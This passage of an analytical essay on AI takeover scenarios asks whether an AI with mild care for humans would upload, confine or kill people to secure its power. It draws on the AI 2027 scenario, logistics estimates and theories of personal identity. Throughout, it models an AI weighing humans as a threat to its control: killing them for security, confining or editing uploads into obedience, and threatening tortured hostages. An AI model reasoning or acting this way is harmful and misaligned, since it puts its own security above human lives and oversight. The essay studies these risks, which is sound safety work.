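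An upload that escaped would be more dangerous than a person who escaped from a habitat, because it could copy itself onto other computers, while the person would be alone in a world full of the AI's machines. For a secure AI, the combined risk could still be tiny. If the uploads have a one-in-a-million chance of ever getting out, and a one-in-a-million chance of then defeating an AI that owns all the industry in the solar system, the chance that they take over is one in a trillion. The AI could reduce the risk further by running them on computers with no network connection. It could never be completely sure that it had found every flaw, but it would have designed the computers itself, and there would be no hidden tools or tunnels to search for.

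Uploaded people would be more dangerous to the AI than people in a habitat if they had plenty of spare computing power and a network connection. On slow, isolated hardware, they would probably be less dangerous, because they could not build machines or touch the ones around them.

### Whether scanning would come in time

An AI that people could still defeat has the strongest reason to fear them, but it probably could not upload them. Even if it invented a scanner 100,000 times as fast as the microscopes in the Wellcome Trust's estimate, it would need at least 16 billion scanners to finish eight billion people within a year, and some way to bring everyone to them. An AI with that much industry would have little to fear from people. If it had a different method, such as microscopic machines that could map a brain from inside, it could presumably use similar machines as weapons.

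However, the AI could preserve people's brains first and learn to scan and run them later. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can take as long as they like to image chemically preserved tissue. Eight billion brains weigh about 11 million tonnes, which fewer than a hundred of the largest cargo ships could carry.

Preserving a living person's brain still kills the body. People who saw robots collecting their neighbours would have as much reason to fight as if the robots were killing them. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected many people, especially religious people who hope their souls will live on, to find uploading more frightening than death. An AI with an insecure hold on power would therefore risk starting the conflict it hoped to avoid if it began rounding people up.

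The AI might kill people first and preserve their brains afterwards. It would have to work fast, because brains decay quickly at body temperature. If it had six hours and each robot took ten minutes per brain, it would need about 220 million robots to preserve everyone. With fewer robots, it could kill people one region at a time, but this would warn everyone else, so trying to save more brains would make the killing more dangerous for the AI.

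An insecure AI that cares only mildly about humans would accept almost none of this danger, and diverting millions of robots during a war would be far too risky for it. The compensation Matolcsi proposes for running uploads is much too small to change that.

The AI could more easily preserve a few thousand brains, perhaps from people who had just died in hospitals it controlled. This might satisfy an AI that only wanted the human species to continue in some form, but not one that cared about each living person, because it would save only about one person in a million.

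An AI that can't yet scan people could instead disarm them and hold them until it can. But guarding them would be dangerous for an AI whose hold on power is insecure, because planning to upload them later doesn't reduce the chance that they will overthrow it in the meantime.

### The ending of *AI 2027*

One of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, appears to describe an AI that kills people for security and keeps scans of their brains. In mid-2030 an AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store copies "for future study or revival".

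But the AI kills these people mainly because they have become an obstacle to its factories and solar panels, not for security. By then, as Greenblatt noted, the AIs have already won. Fear of people restrains them earlier in the story. At the end of 2027, humans can still shut down Agent-5, a predecessor of Consensus-1, so it avoids an open coup and gains influence by giving good advice. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that Agent-5 cares far more about reliability than speed.

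Consensus-1 also lacks the mild care for humans discussed here. It inherits its aims partly from Agent-4, which cares as little about what people want as most humans care about what insects want. Agent-4 does want knowledge, and scans are useful for research. An AI might therefore preserve people's brains without caring about the people at all, if doing so was easy enough.

Kokotajlo and Lifland remark in a note that the scans arguably mean only a few people died. The story gives that reading little support, because the scans are still in a memory bank in 2035. By Greenblatt's standard, nearly everyone would be dead unless the AI eventually ran the scans. Meanwhile, the AI has created human-like creatures that sit in offices all day and approve of its work. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in the same note that the AI could have spared Earth and taken materials from Mercury and the asteroids if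 Earth had been special to it.

The robots also probably could not reach everybody in time. The scenario has factories producing a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If production then doubled every six to twelve months, the factories would make roughly 30 to 60 million more by mid-2030. If each of those robots took ten minutes per brain and had six hours to work, they could preserve only one to two billion people, even if they all did nothing else. A superintelligence might have a quicker method, but it would probably save fewer people if it had to fight at the same time.

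### When uploading changes the AI's decision

Once an AI can scan everyone, uploading them removes nearly all the danger that humans will physically sabotage it. It also removes most of the danger that they will build a rival, as long as the AI limits how much computing power the uploads can use. Uploading helps much less when AIs are racing one another, because scanning people also takes time.

An AI without competitors might upload people to avoid a small remaining risk. Suppose that its chance of losing everything is two in ten billion if it keeps people in a guarded habitat and one in a trillion if it runs them as uploads. Suppose also that either option delays its expansion by a month, which loses it 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of its resources. What it does then depends on how much it cares about people and how far it counts an upload as human survival.

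| Value the AI places on human survival | If uploads count fully | If uploads count a tenth as much as people in bodies |
|---|---|---|
| A billionth of its resources | Uploads people | Keeps people in a habitat |
| A ten-billionth | Uploads people | Kills people |
| A trillionth | Kills people | Kills people |

Keeping people in a habitat carries a risk of two in ten billion, which is too high for the AI that values human survival at a ten-billionth. If uploading is possible, it will upload people instead of killing them, as long as it counts an upload as worth more than about a fifth of a person in a body. The AI that cares ten times as much would keep people in a habitat if uploading were impossible. If it can upload them and counts an upload as worth as much as a person in a body, it will upload them and destroy their bodies to avoid the habitat's risk.

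## Whether a person kept as an upload has survived

An AI that uploads eight billion people and disposes of their bodies has moved humanity somewhere safer if the uploads have experiences and each one is the person whose brain the AI scanned. Otherwise, it has killed everyone and kept very detailed records of them.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that a good enough upload would be conscious. He imagines replacing an awake person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person behaves as before and says that nothing has changed. If the finished system has no experiences, the person's experiences either vanished when one neuron was replaced or faded while the person kept insisting that everything looked and sounded normal. Chalmers finds both hard to believe. His argument assumes that a computer can reproduce what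 each neuron does, and it may not persuade people who think that only living tissue can be conscious. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of professional philosophers, 39% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious and 27% thought that none would.

If uploads have no experiences, the AI has preserved nobody in any sense most people would care about. But even a conscious upload might be somebody else. Chalmers points out that a twin who matched him molecule for molecule would have the same kinds of experiences, yet he would still die if he were killed and the twin were spared.

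### Three views of identity

On the bodily view, a person is a living organism, or perhaps a brain, and lasts only as long as that organism or brain does. On the psychological view, a later person is you if their memories, beliefs and character developed out of yours in the right way. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that identity is not what matters in survival. On his view, an upload would not be you, because it would not have enough of your brain, but being destroyed and copied would be about as good for you as ordinary survival.

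| | A scan that destroys the brain | Gradual replacement | Two uploads run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bodily view** | Death | Probably death | Death, if the scan destroyed the brain |
| **Psychological view** | Survival | Survival | Neither is you, on the usual version |
| **Parfit's view** | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | About as good as survival |

In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson defends the bodily view. He argues that a material thing can exchange all its matter over time, as human bodies do, but not all at once, so sending information about a dog, a stone or a person cannot move them. If we are animals, the person dies when the scan kills the animal, even if a computer then runs the upload.

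A common objection to the view that a person is a whole organism uses an imagined case in which surgeons graft one man's head onto another man's headless body. Most people think that the man who wakes up is the one whose head it was, although most of the body belonged to the other. That is a good reason to doubt the view, but a much weaker reason to think that a person could move to a computer, because in this case the brain moves too.

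The best argument that a person survives uploading relies on gradual replacement. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain with artificial parts each month for 100 months. If no single replacement ends his life, the fully artificial system is still him. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one small replacement killed him or that he died by degrees, which raises the worry that the normal turnover of matter in our brains is killing us too. Chalmers then shortens the process to hours, minutes and seconds. Since the speed seems to make no difference in principle, he asks why replacing the whole brain at once should.

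One answer is that gradual uploading preserves the person because of its intermediate stages. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one by one still have the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards thinking that they would also survive a destructive scan, but is unsure enough that he would hesitate before having one. Olson doubts that anyone could explain why the gradual method would work if the sudden one did not. Gradual replacement avoids changing all of a person's matter at once, but he thinks an organism still can't become a computer.

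The psychological view has difficulty with two uploads of the same person. Both remember the same childhood and have an equal claim to be the original, but one person can't be two people. The usual solution is that a person survives only if there is exactly one successor. Olson finds this arbitrary, because whether you survived in one computer would depend on whether the AI had also started a copy in another. The rule would even make a harmless scan fatal, since it would leave two successors, one in your body and one in the computer. On another version of the view, you are whichever successor is most closely connected to you, which would be the one in your body if it was still alive.

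Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. Olson considers the similar idea that a person is a pattern, and objects that patterns don't change, whereas people do, for example when they fall asleep and wake up.

Parfit's view avoids the problem of two uploads because it does not require either of them to be you. Olson tests the view by imagining kidnappers who scan you harmlessly, then let you choose whether they torture you or your upload. If the upload had everything that matters to you about survival, you should not mind which of you was tortured, even if you were completely selfish. Olson would much rather they tortured the upload, though he admits that he may be wrong about what matters. His example is a weaker objection to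 Parfit after an AI takeover in which no body survives, because the original person is then no longer alive alongside the upload.

An AI that wanted to be more certain that people survived could replace their brains gradually while they were awake. It would need machines able to work on individual neurons inside eight billion living brains, and people would remain a physical threat until it finished. At Chalmers's rate of 1% a month, the replacement would take more than eight years. If it took only a few minutes per person, the added danger to the AI might be very small.

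### How many people would have died

About a thousand philosophers in the 2020 survey also answered a question about whether someone survives if a digital emulation replaces their brain. Of these, 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person dies, 28% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 18% gave some other answer. The question did not distinguish sudden from gradual replacement, so some who chose death might make an exception for Chalmers's gradual method.

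Philosophers were less pessimistic about a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a new one from different matter. 40% said the person would die and 35% said the person would survive. Some of the resistance to uploading therefore seems to come from doubts about computers as well as copying. People's answers also depend on their theory of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67% of those who favoured a psychological view thought that a person would survive the teleporter, compared with 12% of those who favoured a biological view.

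Greenblatt, in his notes for Redwood Research, counts uploading as death if the person would object to it on reflection, so his definition does not depend on a theory of identity. People might object because they think the upload would be someone else, or because they would strongly dislike what happened to them afterwards. If all eight billion people were divided as the philosophers were, and everyone who called uploading death objected to it, an AI that uploaded everyone would have killed about 4.3 billion people, but it would not have caused extinction by his definition.

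His test doesn't specify what people should compare uploading with. Someone who would never give up a healthy body might still accept uploading if the alternative were certain death. The AI also can't find out whether people survived uploading by asking the uploads. They would probably say that they had, as Chalmers expects, but a copy that was a different person would say the same. And if the AI had altered them to approve of what it did, their approval would not be evidence of consent.

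Soares told Christiano that most people he meets doubt that an upload of them would still be them. He thinks most would call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran a stored scan of their brains, even if the upload had a lovely future. He was somewhat persuaded that never mentioning this possibility could mislead people, and considered adding a footnote about it to his claims that everyone would die.

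Christiano replied that the distinction between uploading and death matters if an AI cares about people at the level of a trillionth, but that at a billionth he doesn't think humans have to die. This fits the earlier estimate that an AI would accept a month's delay if it cared at the level of a billionth, but not at a trillionth. However, his reply is about resources, and an AI that cared at the level of a billionth might still think people in their bodies are too dangerous to keep.

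### What the AI counts as survival

An AI that cares about humans will act on its own view of what counts as keeping them alive (s in the earlier formula), not on people's views about uploading. If it thinks that uploads preserve people and the people disagree, it may kill them while doing what it considers enough to save them.

An AI could also be unsure whether uploading preserves people. Suppose it took the philosophers' answers as a guide and put the chance at 28%. The previous section compared a guarded habitat, which carried a two-in-ten-billion risk of total loss, with uploads, which carried a one-in-a-trillion risk. An AI that valued human survival at a billionth of its resources would choose the habitat, because it would switch to uploads only if it thought they had at least an 80% chance of preserving people. If it valued survival at a ten-billionth, the habitat would be too dangerous.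 It would then upload everyone, even though it thought this would probably kill them, because a 28% chance of preserving them was better than none.

Conversely, an AI might value living bodies and give very little weight to uploads. If it judged bodies too dangerous to keep, it could kill people who would gladly have accepted uploading.

Stored scans are the most troubling case. An AI that values a stored scan as much as a running upload has no reason to run it, and a small security reason not to. It could scan everyone, kill them and leave the files in storage forever, and this would fully satisfy its care for humanity. Even on the psychological view, it is doubtful that these people would still exist, since nobody thinks or feels anything while the files are in storage. If someone ran the scans a thousand years later, a person who accepts uploading as survival could compare the gap to a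 long coma.

An AI might want even less, only that human-like minds exist. It could then kill everyone without scanning them and simulate new humans whenever it liked, which would avoid both the delay of scanning and the danger from living people. But nobody now alive would have survived. The new minds would not have the bodies or brains of people now alive, and their memories would not have developed from those people's memories. Without that connection, they would also lack what Parfit thinks matters in survival. If people are abstract patterns, a new mind that happened to match someone exactly might count as that person, but the AI would have to reproduce an entire mind by accident.

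Chalmers discusses an intermediate case in which a superintelligence reconstructs someone from brain images, videos, writings and other people's memories. These records connect the reconstruction to a particular person. Chalmers thinks people who accept ordinary uploading as survival could accept this too if the reconstruction were good enough. For most people alive today, however, the records would leave out most of their memories. Greenblatt's count excludes simulated humans who do not descend from living people, so by that count an AI could create trillions of them and still have caused human extinction.

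### What life would be like

An AI might keep people alive in a way they would hate. If it cares only about the number of survivors, it has a security reason to confine them, and it could confine uploads by leaving exits out of their world.

Editing people is more dangerous than confining them, because it may leave nobody for the AI to preserve. *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* suggests that an AI might let humanity grow and change, but steer it towards the AI's own strange preferences. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign of their minds if it happened gradually, with enough psychological continuity at each stage. On Chalmers's view, an AI could therefore turn someone into a contented, obedient creature over many years without ending their life. Greenblatt would count the same process as death unless the person had given informed consent. His standard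 seems better suited to the case of an AI with a security motive, which could gain a lot by removing people's wish to resist.

Leaving people's minds alone would not guarantee them a good life either. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI that uploads everyone and then ignores them, whoever first masters the simulated world rules it until the stars die out. Unlike a human dictator, an uploaded one need not grow old and die, and its subjects might be unable to escape even by dying. The AI could prevent this with a few simple rules about who can alter the software, but it would have to care about how people lived as well as whether they existed. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine an AI that grants people's wishes for spite and vengeance as well as for love and joy.

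A pleasant simulation might not satisfy everyone. In the 2020 survey, 77% of philosophers said they would not enter an "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences they like, and 13% said they would. The comparison is imperfect because uploads who shared a world would have one another for company, but the result suggests that many people want more from life than enjoyable experiences.

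Wei Dai worried that some outcomes could be worse than death, since an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty or enjoy exercising arbitrary power. For purely selfish reasons, he thought he might prefer that such an AI kill everyone, and he would take his chances with copies of himself elsewhere in the multiverse, though he stressed that he was very confused about how to think about this. He also feared that people who heard "a 50% chance of death" would imagine long and happy lives in the other 50%.

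Christiano doubts that AIs taking power are the main source of such terrible futures. He expects AI training to produce little spite, but Wei Dai answered that spite could come from training AIs against one another or from a clumsy attempt to teach them justice. An AI could also hurt people without spite. Greenblatt mentions that it might do so to carry out a threat, and thinks the result would probably be worse than death. An AI at war with humans could threaten to torture the uploads it held unless the remaining humans surrendered. It could make as many copies of each hostage as its computers could run.

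How much a person should fear this for their own sake depends on the same theories of identity. If an upload would be you, or would have what matters to you about survival, then you have reason to dread its suffering. On the bodily view, you would already be dead and somebody else would be suffering, which is just as terrible for them. But on that view Wei Dai's copies elsewhere would also be other people, so he would lose the comfort he finds in them.
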